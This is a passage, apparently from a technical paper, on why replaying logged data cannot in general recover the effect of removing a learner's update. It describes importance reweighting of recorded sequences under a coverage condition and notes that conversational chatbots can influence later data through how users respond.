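More detailed replay can't close the gap in general. Rege constructs environments that match in the original probability of every possible future and in how the learner would respond to each, but removing the same update has different effects in them. The effects differ because the environments would react differently to the changed learner. Researchers can estimate the effect from logged data if the learner influences later data only through its choice of actions and the probabilities of those choices are known. They reweight the recorded sequences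 by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to produce them. This requires that the original learner had some chance of producing every sequence the changed learner could produce. A chatbot that learns from conversations may influence later data in other ways, because people can change what they ask in response to how it has changed.
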